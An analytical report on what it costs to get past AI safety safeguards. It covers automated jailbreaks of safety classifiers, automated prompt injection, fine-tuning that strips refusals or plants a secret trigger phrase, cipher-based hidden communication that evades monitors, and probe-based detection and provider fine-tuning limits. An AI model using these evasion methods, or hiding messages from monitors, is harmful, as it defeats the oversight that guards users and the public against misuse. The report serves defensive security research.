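A classifier that blocks requests gives the attacker only one bit of information per query, blocked or not blocked. A plainly dangerous question stays blocked after any small change to the surrounding text, so the attacker can't tell whether the change brought the request closer to getting through. Until 2026, the known successful attacks on these classifiers came from people, not software.

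*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) showed that an automated attack can succeed with only a single bit of feedback per query. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, attacked the classifiers for biological misuse that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in November 2025. Each search produced text that an attacker can add to forbidden questions to get them past the classifier, including questions not used in the search. Anthropic knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had beaten its Constitutional Classifiers, and OpenAI knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without a human-written starting point.

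| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| API charges | $330 | $210 |
| Charge per query | 0.050 cents | 0.026 cents |
| Queries per dollar | 2,000 | about 3,800 |

The price per query is presumably so low because the attacker needs only the verdict, not a long answer. The large search against Constitutional Classifiers was affordable at 2,000 queries per dollar, but it would have cost $6,600 at one cent per query.

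Davies and colleagues scored the resulting answers by how many of the required technical details they contained. Without the attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored 0%. With it, the average on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 25.5%, and to 68% when the team added simple follow-up prompting. The average on GPT-5 rose to 75.6%. Taking the best result from up to 50 queries per question raised the scores to 80.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 94.3% on GPT-5. The averages leave out queries that returned nothing, so they measure the quality of the answers returned, not the chance of getting one. The team used different questions for the two companies, so comparing the scores doesn't show which company has stronger defences.

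The $330 and $210 are only part of the attack's cost. The method took months of research and development, and the wages for that work must have far exceeded the API bill. The team withheld its code, the attack texts and important details of the method. It then watched experienced research engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public paper, and concluded that getting a copy to work on real systems would take substantial further research. Davies and colleagues point out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers, who may have neither the time nor the ability to do that research.

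It is unclear how long skill will remain an obstacle. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn papers about jailbreaks into working software. The agents reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, with success rates typically within about six percentage points of the published ones. However, the agents could consult the original code for 22 of the 30, and all the attacks came from papers that report results on standard public tests. The results suggest that publishing a complete method now removes most of the labour for the next attacker, but they do not show that an agent could fill in details that a security institute has deliberately left out.

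The accounts were also exempt from bans. Hundreds of thousands of queries set off a very large number of flags, and Davies and colleagues expect that a provider would have banned an ordinary customer. OpenAI says it made a similar arrangement for earlier tests by the same institute, switching off some of its enforcement so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately. This is a sensible way to test a classifier, but it leaves replacement accounts and delays from rate limits out of the bill. A real attacker could pay many times more, depending on how soon the provider notices the flags.

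Finally, the search dealt only with the classifiers. Claude and GPT-5 are also trained to refuse such questions, and the team got past that training with a simple jailbreak that a person had found. So only the attack on the classifiers was "fully automated". This omission probably matters least for the cost because, according to Davies and colleagues, human attackers have routinely beaten models' own training and struggle mainly with dedicated classifiers.

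The $330 search would add 33 cents per question if spread over 1,000 questions, on top of the one to 50 calls that each question takes. Blocking one text wouldn't help much, because a single search yielded 135 to choose from when Anthropic researchers ran the attack for a later study.

### Human hours and machine queries

Before this attack, the best-known figure for the strength of Constitutional Classifiers, about 3,700 hours of attempts, came from a public challenge. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a demonstration version to answer eight forbidden questions. According to Davies and colleagues, participants spent those hours on more than 300,000 chats over seven days, for a reward of up to $15,000. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

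People often confuse this exercise with an earlier one that Sharma and colleagues report. In the earlier exercise, 405 invited participants attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours, and nobody got detailed answers to all ten questions. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so the result is weaker evidence of how well a product that people would want to use can resist attack.

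Next to 3,700 hours, $330 looks like a collapse in the price of an attack. But the two figures measure different things.

| | 3,700 hours | $330 |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Everyone's time, including all the failures | API charges for one successful search |
| What was attacked | The model and its classifiers, in a public demonstration | The classifiers on a commercial model nine months later |
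| What it leaves out | The participants' earlier experience | Months of research, bans, and the jailbreak for the main model |

The hours measure the work of discovering an attack, so they should be compared with the research time behind the automated attack. Davies and colleagues give that only as "months". If all six named authors had worked on nothing else, four months would have come to about 3,800 hours. They probably spent less, but the comparison shows that automation may not have saved much work on the first success. It reduced the work needed for the second, because an attacker can rerun the software on a new version of the classifier, while a crowd would have to start over.

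The numbers of attempts were also broadly similar. The public exercise took more than 300,000 chats, each of which could contain several messages, and the automated search took 660,000 queries. The software did not save on attempts, but each one cost only a twentieth of a cent and required no human attention.

### Do jailbroken models lose ability?

Another reason defenders have had to think that attacks are expensive is that a jailbroken model might give worse answers. Many jailbreaks surround the question with long instructions or disguise it in code, which the model has to process while it works on the problem. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the *jailbreak tax*. A high tax would make each useful answer cost more than an estimate based on the success rate alone.

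Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much jailbreaks lower the test scores of five Anthropic models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five biology tests and compared the scores with those from the same questions asked plainly. Losses are given as a share of the plain score, so a drop from 80% to 60% is a 25% loss. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1%. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed the most reasoning.

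Zhu and colleagues traced much of the difference to how the jailbreaks disguise the question. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide it in some kind of code, which the weaker models often failed to decode, so they could not work on the biology. If that is the main reason for the difference, the tax will keep shrinking as models improve.

The tax also varies with the task. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on the test that depends most on recalling facts and 21.8% on the one that needs the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task that the model carried out by itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. An attacker may get nearly the full ability of the model when asking for facts, but may not when giving it a long task.

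The automated attack on classifiers reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 by only 2%, and it got 92 to 100% of a set of 25 harmful questions past the classifiers on three protected Claude models. The more complicated codes that got past the classifiers reduced the model's ability by about a third. Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the automated attack's texts that fooled the classifier best did more damage to the answers than the others, and found that they did not.

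The study's limits affect how far the 7.7% can be trusted. It covers one company's models, uses harmless multiple-choice questions in place of dangerous ones, and, for each jailbreak, counts the best of ten ways of asking. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers. Still, Anthropic would have benefited from the opposite result, and its researchers advise companies not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

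### Automated prompt injection

Google's three automated attacks for finding universal prompt injections show what such a search costs. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google had trained to resist such attacks.

In the tests below, the attacker tries to get the user's passport number. "Answers only" is Google's version of Tree of Attacks with Pruning, and the figures in brackets are the number of queries needed to develop the best attack text.

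| Where the text is planted | Attack | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Answers only | 99.8% (2,700) | 53.6% (2,160) |
| Email | Probabilities, text written by a model | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) |
| Email | Probabilities, random tokens added | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Calendar | Answers only | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Calendar | Probabilities, text written by a model | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
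| Calendar | Probabilities, random tokens added | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% |

The attack with the least access had the highest success rate in all four comparisons, and it never needed more than 4,320 queries. Shi and colleagues put the cost of producing a highly successful attack text against Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10. These results weaken the case for hiding probabilities as a defence. The leaked training loss helped Labunets's team because their software was choosing between pieces of gibberish and needed a number to rank them. An attacking model that writes its attempts in plain language can use the replies as guidance instead.

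Training nearly eliminated the random-token attack, but the answers-only attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test. Google had included the email tool in the training but not the calendar tool, so the model seems to have learned to resist this attack mainly on the tools it was trained with. Combining the training with an instruction not to reveal private information worked best, cutting the success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that such an instruction may be hard to use in a real product, because users sometimes want the assistant to share their details with someone they trust.

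The same experiment shows that testing only with old attacks can make a new model look much safer than it is. A collection of injections that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. All these tests used the bare model, without the further protections in Google's products and with no limit on the attacker's queries.

### How models from 2026 fare

Companies have begun to publish attack success rates by number of attempts. The technology news site VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A company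 choosing where to use the model would learn more from comparing the two settings than from averaging them.

That spring, the UK AI Security Institute still found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak defeated the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including requests in which the model acted over many steps.

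Other claims of success are harder to judge. In June 2026, a researcher said that they had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the dispute illustrates how an attack can look cheap because the attacker accepts an answer that a stricter judge would reject.

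Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model yet on an outside test of prompt injection. However, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to plain harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

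OpenAI reports similar gains for GPT-6 Astra, which it says refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of such a gap can come from the choice of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its fixed set of jailbreaks consists of prompts designed to beat earlier models, so those models naturally do worse on them. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacking model not used in Astra's training.

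The card also applies a version of the shared budget to longer conversations. An attacking model gets *n* attempts, and Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. The pass rate is therefore 1 − ASR(*n*) in the notation above. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too. The jailbreak tests cover the model alone, but customers also face the classifiers that OpenAI runs around it.

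The share of requests on which the model resisted prompt injections planted in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of the earlier rate. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have needed 18 of them for an even chance of success before and would need about 330 now. The real number could be much higher for a well-protected task and much lower for a weak spot. Against Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attacks failed in one setting, but nearly one in five succeeded on the first attempt in another.

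## Can customers train the safeguards out of a hosted model?

Every attack described so far, including the search that used Google's leaked training loss, leaves the hosted model's weights practically unchanged. But a customer can also use a fine-tuning interface as intended, to change the model, and choose examples that weaken its refusals. Hiding the loss doesn't prevent this, since the customer doesn't need to see it.

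The leak endangered other users, but a retrained copy normally serves only the account that trained it, so the danger is what its owner does with the answers. The cost also differs from that of a jailbreak, which may fail on the next question. A customer pays for training once and, in the simplest case, can then ask forbidden questions in plain words.

### Why a few examples are enough

Fine-tuning lowers the same kind of loss as an optimisation-based attack. The attack keeps the weights, θ, fixed and looks for a better input. Fine-tuning keeps the examples fixed and looks for a change in the weights, Δ:

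$$\min_{\Delta}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}-\log p(y_j\mid x_j;\,\theta+\Delta).$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the request in example *j* and *y*ⱼ is the answer the customer supplies. The calculation is the same whether that answer is a polite reply to a complaint or something the provider forbids.

A model learns most of what it knows, including dangerous knowledge, before its developer trains it to refuse, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". They raised the rate of harmful answers from Llama 2, an open-weight model, from 0.3% to 50% with ten harmful examples and five updates to its weights. None of the test questions appeared in the training examples, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

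The early cost figures for training safeguards out of hosted models come from that experiment and a similar one on GPT-4, reported in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023).

| | Qi and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Training examples | 10 | 340 |
| Cost | under $0.20 | under $245 |
| Harmful answers before training | 1.8% | 6.8% |
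| Harmful answers after training | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Test requests | 330 | 59 |

The two costs are not directly comparable. The 20 cents covers only OpenAI's charge for training. About three-quarters of the $245 is for writing, answering and checking the examples, and the remaining $63 is an estimated training charge, because OpenAI had no public price for training GPT-4. The success rates are also defined differently. Qi's team counted only answers that a judge model gave the highest score for harm, while Zhan's team also counted answers that helped but advised against the act. The retrained GPT-4 remained about as capable as the original, scoring 81.3% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 82.0%.

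Customers can weaken a model's refusals by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. They suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less safe. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls customer fine-tuning "fundamentally at odds" with the original model's guardrails in a policy brief. A provider therefore cannot conclude from weakened refusals that a customer is an attacker.

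### What providers check

Providers can screen a customer's examples before training and test the model afterwards. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both checks for three GPT-4 models. The service first checks the training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds any above a set severity. After training, it runs simulated conversations with the new model and blocks the model if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark. The test applies to customers who still have access to OpenAI's fine-tuning platform, which the company is closing.

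Both companies tell the customer which categories failed. Honest customers need this information to correct their data, but it also gives attackers a hint about what to change. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job, so a rejected attack there can cost nothing.

Screening depends heavily on the quality of the classifier. Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100. But neither the tool nor GPT-4 flagged a second set of ten examples, which contained nothing harmful and trained the model to put obedience first. After training on those ten, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 87.3% of the time. After Zhan's team reported its attack, OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts, but the team's training examples still passed.

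Testing the finished model has a different weakness, because the tester may not know the wording an attacker would use to get harmful answers. Qi and colleagues trained a model to give harmful answers only when a request contained a secret phrase. In tests without the phrase, 4.2% of its answers were harmful, close to the original model's 1.8%, but adding the phrase raised the rate to 63.3%.

The provider runs the training job, so it can also intervene. When Qi's team mixed 100 examples of proper refusals into a set of 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still far above the rate before training. Other researchers try to build models that resist harmful training from the start. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, object that tests of these defences usually assume a fixed amount of training, while an attacker who has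 the weights can train for longer. The objection is weaker for a hosted model, because its provider can limit how much training a customer can buy.

### The argument against checking examples one at a time

Better classifiers would have caught more of the harmful data from 2023. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that no classifier that checks each example separately can be good enough. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which later ran the $330 search against Constitutional Classifiers.

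The kind of check they have in mind gives each example *z* a verdict *f*(*z*), which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and adds up the verdicts. It rejects a dataset of *n* examples if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z_i)>k,$$

where *k* is the number of bad examples that the provider tolerates. Now suppose that every example is an exchange that an innocent customer could have had with the original model. A check that allows those exchanges for innocent customers gives each of them a 0, and the sum stays at zero however large the dataset is.

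A model can still learn something forbidden from such a dataset, because the information can lie in the relation between examples. Two people might agree, for example, that ordering tea means yes and ordering coffee means no. A waiter who sees one order has no reason to suspect this, and banning tea would only inconvenience other guests. A model's wording can carry a hidden message in the same way. If it has four equally natural ways to phrase a reply, its choice among them can carry two bits, enough to answer a multiple-choice question with four options.

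The argument rests on two assumptions. First, the provider must allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as requests to translate or classify it. Moderators and researchers need to make such requests, and OpenAI's published rules for its models allowed them. Second, the model's harmless replies must vary in the same ways across many questions, which is normal for a program that picks its words partly at random.

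Davies and colleagues tested two versions of such an attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also built two monitors of their own, one for violations of OpenAI's rules and one for anything suspicious, and ran them on the fine-tuned model's exchanges. The table gives the share of 61 forbidden questions about explosive devices that GPT-4o answered correctly without being blocked. Guessing would give 25%.

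| Attack | No monitors | Both monitors |
|---|---|---|
| New attack, first version | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| New attack, second version | 98.4% | 82.0% |
| Earlier disguised attack, first version | 90.2% | 34.4% |
| Earlier disguised attack, second version | 62.3% | 16.4% |

The monitors worked against the earlier attacks, which used odd-looking text, but mostly failed against ordinary-looking exchanges. Banning harmful text from the training data did not solve the problem either. When the team trained only on harmless questions, the attacks still scored between 69% and 97% across two sets of forbidden questions with both monitors running.

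These figures show that the attack is possible in principle, but they are weaker evidence that it is dangerous in practice. The questions were multiple-choice, and in the main experiment the attacker already had the answers to several hundred similar ones. An attacker who wanted a long technical procedure would have to extract it in tiny pieces over many requests. Davies and colleagues describe how that might work but did not test it, and they say that other attacks are more practical.

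### Checks that the argument leaves open

The formula above covers only checks that add up separate verdicts. A provider could instead use a check *g*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) that considers all the examples together, like someone who compares a month of tea and coffee orders with the questions that came before them. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule this out. They showed that a model can learn several wordings for each answer, which should make the pattern harder to find, but they didn't test this against a whole-dataset detector. The conference version, more narrowly titled *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, recommends research on "multi-point defences". The institute's summary of the first version overstates the evidence by calling current defences "ineffective".

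Once the customer starts using the model, a safety classifier that checks one exchange at a time has the same blind spot as the screening of training data. Monitoring exchanges in batches avoids it, at least in principle, and so does checking the model's internal activity, which contains more information than the text.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent (Claude Sonnet 4) to check the whole training job. They gave it the dataset, the original model and the retrained model, and asked it to score the risk from 0 to 10. The agent can read the data, guess how the attacker plans to phrase requests, and try that phrasing on the retrained model, which addresses the weakness of ordinary tests. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, ordinary tests alone caught 19.4% of the attacks, while the agent with all its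 tools caught 56.2%.

The team used eight kinds of attack and five harmless datasets, and audited each resulting model 20 times. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, and the true rate could easily be several times higher. Even at 1%, most of the customers flagged would be honest. If a provider ran 10,000 training jobs and ten of them were attacks, the agent would flag about six attackers and 100 honest customers. A human would have to review the flags before the provider closed any accounts.

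If each attempt has the same independent 56.2% chance of detection, an attacker would need an average of 2.3 attempts per success. That would roughly double the price of an attack, and the attacker might also need a new account after each failure. But an attacker would choose the kind of attack the agent misses most often. The eight kinds tested did not include the one Davies and colleagues designed, so it is still unknown whether such an audit would find it. Egler and colleagues left monitoring of the model's later use to future work.

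### Attacks on commercial services since 2025

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers train at the time. They scored answers to 60 forbidden requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as possible), and their best attack scored close to 1 on models from all three companies. A training job cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge did about as well after the attack as before it.

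OpenAI's service screened the training data, as did the Amazon service that offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Google's Vertex AI did not. The attack worked on all three services, but the study contains evidence that screening helps. On Google's models, the team compared data designed to evade the other companies' screening with data that was openly harmful. The openly harmful data made Gemini 1.5 Flash about 50 percentage points more harmful than the evasive data did, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 10 to 20 points more harmful. Having to evade screening would therefore limit the damage much more on the older model than on the newer one.

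Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone who releases a model that customers can train also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable but has no safeguards. The scores support this for the models they tested, but don't show what happens when a strong safety classifier also checks every exchange with the retrained model.

In *TrojanPraise*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) found another way past the screening of training data. They tested five open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and their highest attack success rate was 95.88%. The best result out of seven models is a poor guide to the average, but it shows that the screening problem from 2023 remained.

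*Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Haiku 4.5 with co-authors from Anthropic, provides the most direct evidence on classifiers. Constitutional Classifiers checked both the training data and the resulting model's exchanges, and blocked all the harmful material that the team left undisguised. So removing a model's refusals is not enough to get forbidden answers past a good classifier, at least on the subjects it covers.

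However, the team also trained the model to communicate in a form that the classifiers could not read, and more than 99% of its outputs then passed. On a set of expert questions about weapons, the retrained model scored 85.2%, close to the 89.4% of a version without safety training. It lost 5% or less of its ability on three reasoning tests. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary jailbreaks had reduced the same model's ability by an average of 33.1%, so fine-tuning can nearly remove the jailbreak tax. The tests differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Sel and colleagues note that unrestricted fine-tuning was not yet available for the most capable models.

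A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text, still detected the disguised content. Given one harmful and one harmless text, both disguised, the probes ranked them correctly 97 to 99% of the time. They did no better than chance on models without the special training, because those models could not decode the text. The retrained model has to decode a request to be useful to the attacker, and the probe detects the decoded meaning.

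The team tried to train models to evade the probes and failed. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the team also cites earlier work in which attackers reduced the detection rate of such probes from 100% to zero. The team also did not establish how many false alarms the probes would raise among real customers.

### An attack that no longer needs fine-tuning

Closing the fine-tuning interface stops customers from changing the weights, but it does not stop every attack that researchers first demonstrated through fine-tuning. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) reports that newer models can learn a cipher from the conversation alone, through the ordinary API.

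The attack succeeded in all five attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 and on Gemini 3 Flash, and in four out of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GPT-5.5 it succeeded in one out of five, but it worked every time when Rivasseau combined it with a known jailbreak. The attack failed on three older or smaller models, which were not good enough at the disguise and produced only gibberish or vague fragments. This suggests that this kind of attack becomes easier as models improve.

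With only five attempts per model, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of little more than 50%. The answers were also worse than those from retrained models. They contained spelling mistakes that could break a computer program, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave little detail and often stopped partway through. An attacker who needs a long and accurate procedure would still gain a lot from fine-tuning.

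The attack also required Rivasseau to switch off the model's reasoning. With reasoning on, the model first works out the request in plain English, which makes its safety training more likely to work. Providers can block this version of the attack by making reasoning compulsory, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI still lets customers switch reasoning off on some of its GPT-6 models, though Rivasseau did not test those. Compulsory reasoning makes each answer more expensive, and the classifiers still cannot read the disguised text.

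A provider that closes access to fine-tuning removes the cheap and reliable way to get high-quality forbidden answers, including the 20-cent attack of 2023. It still needs a defence against disguised requests, because attackers can now send them through the ordinary API. Probes might defend against these requests on both routes, but in the tests by Sel and colleagues they worked only on models that had learned the disguise through training.

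## What limits have providers put on fine-tuning, and what do they cost developers?

In early 2025, Google and OpenAI limited the settings that fine-tuning customers could choose, and they later began to close their fine-tuning services. The limits did little harm to honest developers. The closures are far more harmful, because developers who can't train a model lose every benefit of fine-tuning. Google limited its settings to stop a specific attack, but neither company has presented its closure as a security measure.

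### How Google stopped the leak

Labunets and colleagues reported the leaked training loss to Google on 18 November 2024. In Google's first public response, a spokesperson called defence against such attacks "an ongoing priority" but did not address the technique directly, according to Android Authority. Google changed the fine-tuning service in early April 2025, about four and a half months after the report.

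Google raised the minimum learning rate available to customers from practically zero to 0.001, and the minimum batch size from one example to four.

The learning rate controls how far training moves the model's weights. In the simplest form of training, each update turns the weights θₜ into

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L_t(\theta_t),$$

where η is the learning rate and ∇*L*ₜ is the direction that would raise the loss on the current examples fastest. The attack relied on an η of practically zero, which left the weights where they were. Under the new floor, the model changes with every update, and the loss falls whether or not the planted text has improved. The attacker then can't easily tell a better text from a better-trained model.

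A batch is the group of examples that the service processes before each update, and the service reports one loss per batch. If it reports the average, and four versions of a planted text have losses of 12, 16, 17 and 19, the customer sees only 16. An attacker therefore can't identify the version with a loss of 12, which is the one to keep. In batches of four, a job with 1,000 examples now returns 250 batch losses instead of 1,000 individual losses. Google says customers "can no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs".

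The learning-rate floor probably hinders the attack more than the larger batch does. An average still contains some information about the individual values, so the larger batch alone might only have slowed the search. Labunets and colleagues report no test of the attack against the new limits, and Google closed the service the following month, so how well the fix works is unproven.

OpenAI set a similar minimum learning rate around January 2025. Labunets's team noticed because it was trying its attack on GPT-4 models with learning rates below the new minimum. The team had not yet sent OpenAI a report, and it does not know why OpenAI made the change. The team compared the limits of several services in April 2025.

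| Service | Lowest learning-rate setting | Smallest batch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, before the fix | practically zero | 1 |
| Gemini API, after the fix | 0.001 | 4 |
| Google's Vertex AI | practically zero | chosen by the service |
| OpenAI | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Anthropic's Claude on Amazon | 0.1 | chosen by the service |

The settings in the second column are not all on the same scale. Some services multiply the customer's number by a learning rate that the service chooses. An OpenAI customer, for instance, could go as low as one hundred-thousandth of OpenAI's own rate. The Vertex AI entry may have been out of date by April, because login errors kept the team from rechecking it.

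### Do honest developers need the settings they lost?

Labunets and colleagues doubt that such limits are a workable defence, because the settings that help an attacker also help honest customers. The best learning rate depends on the size of the dataset, and a low rate often makes training more stable. They add that fine-tuning is expensive to offer, so a service that loses customers because of its restrictions may not be worth running.

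A provider can block the learning rates used in the attack and still leave developers plenty of room. The attack used rates many trillions of times lower than Google's new minimum, so that training would leave the model unchanged. Honest developers who choose a low rate still want the model to learn, only slowly, so they don't need rates that low.

Google could have left developers more room. Its *Fine-tuning tutorial* for the Gemini API teaches a model to count, using 15 examples such as "twenty two" followed by "twenty three". The tutorial uses a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of two. Google later made 0.001 the minimum learning rate and four the minimum batch size, which ruled out the tutorial's batch size. This is a small loss because, although the larger batch roughly halves the number of updates over the tutorial's five passes through the data, from 38 to 19, developers can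 add passes.

The learning-rate floor could matter more. Google Cloud suggests lowering the rate to avoid *overfitting*, where a model memorises its examples and handles new cases badly, in its guide for paying customers, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. A Gemini API customer who started from the tutorial's rate could no longer lower it, though they could still try fewer passes over the examples. Labunets's team did not measure how far the floor could drop before the losses became useful to an attacker again, so it is unclear whether Google needed to set it as high as 0.001.

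A minimum learning rate that suits one service can also be wrong for another. *From research to production*, a worked example for Google's cloud, trains an open-weight model on mathematics problems at a learning rate of 0.00002, one-fiftieth of the Gemini minimum. That job changes all the weights of a different model, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But a regulator who set a single minimum for every service would risk banning ordinary work.

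Most developers seem to need only limited control over fine-tuning settings. *Mastering Model Adaptation* (Brown, 2026) gives three reasons to fine-tune, which are to get more consistent answers, to make small models that are cheaper and faster, and to improve accuracy in specialised subjects. None of these requires extreme settings. Google Cloud recommends keeping the default settings for the first job, and its form has no field for batch size.

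Developers do need to see the loss. Oracle's *Hyperparameters for Fine-Tuning a Model in Generative AI* gives similar advice about default settings, but also tells customers to check the accuracy and loss and train again if they are unhappy with the result. Google's fix therefore kept the more useful part of the service, because it restricted the settings and still reported the loss. Hiding the loss and leaving the settings free would have stopped the same attack but harmed honest customers more.

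### Other ways to protect the loss

A provider could also make the loss harder to exploit without changing the learning rate. The options burden honest developers to different degrees, and comparing the size of an attack with that of an ordinary job helps show how the options differ. One search by Labunets's team used 90 jobs of 1,000 examples each, while Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for an ordinary job. The table uses 500 examples and three passes for the ordinary job, 500 tokens per example for both, and an illustrative training price of $5 per million tokens, which is not any provider's actual price.

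| | One attack search | One ordinary job |
|---|---|---|
| Examples processed | 90,000 | 1,500 |
| Tokens processed | 45 million | 0.75 million |
| Charge for training | $225 | $3.75 |
| Extra waiting if losses arrive a day late | 90 days | 1 day |

*Charging for jobs* would have raised the cost of the Gemini attack more than any other option here. At the assumed price, a search that cost 2 or 18 cents would cost more than $225, and the team's 40 searches on one model would cost $9,000. An attacker with one valuable target might still pay $225. Google already charged for training on its enterprise service. According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, the bill depends on the number of tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes, so it rises with the volume of training a search needs.

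Free training was useful to people with small projects. In *Bring Back Free Fine Tuning*, a post on Google's forum, Manuel_Cojulun asked the company to restore it. A charge of a few dollars would not stop most people with small projects, but having to set up a cloud billing account might. Another developer called the enterprise service's billing system "scary".

*Delaying the loss figures* would slow an attacker because each job in the search depends on the results of an earlier one. Even if the attacker split the search into parts and ran them in parallel, each part would still take weeks. Ordinary customers would also have to wait a day to see how their training went. This would be irritating, and it could be expensive, because developers couldn't see the loss rising in time to cancel a bad job. Google Cloud updates its figures in real time. A provider could compromise by showing a rough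 trend immediately and the exact figures later.

*Rounding the losses* has a less even effect. An honest developer mostly wants to see whether the loss is falling over many updates, while an attacker has to rank individual texts that may differ by a single token. Coarse rounding would give many of those texts the same loss and hide small improvements. But it would also affect honest developers, especially those training models to give short answers, because their losses can be small. If a model learns to sort messages with one-word labels, its loss might fall from 0.7 to 0.1 as the probability it gives the right label rises from about 50% to 90%. Rounded to whole numbers, those losses become 1 and 0, which hides all the progress in between.

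*Random ordering* hides which example produced each loss. The Gemini service already shuffled the examples, but it used the same order for every job of the same size, so the team could match each loss to its text. A new order for each job would prevent that. Labunets and colleagues object that an attacker could submit one example per job, and they describe a way to recover some of the information from larger jobs. But submitting one example per job would be very slow because every job takes time to start. Most developers would barely notice a random order, but those who want to repeat a training run exactly could not do so unless they could fix the order, as OpenAI allowed.

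A limit on simultaneous jobs makes these measures more effective. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, every project can run at least one tuning job at a time by default, and customers have to request more. That is enough for an ordinary developer with one dataset, but an attacker who wants to run many searches has to request more capacity or open more accounts.

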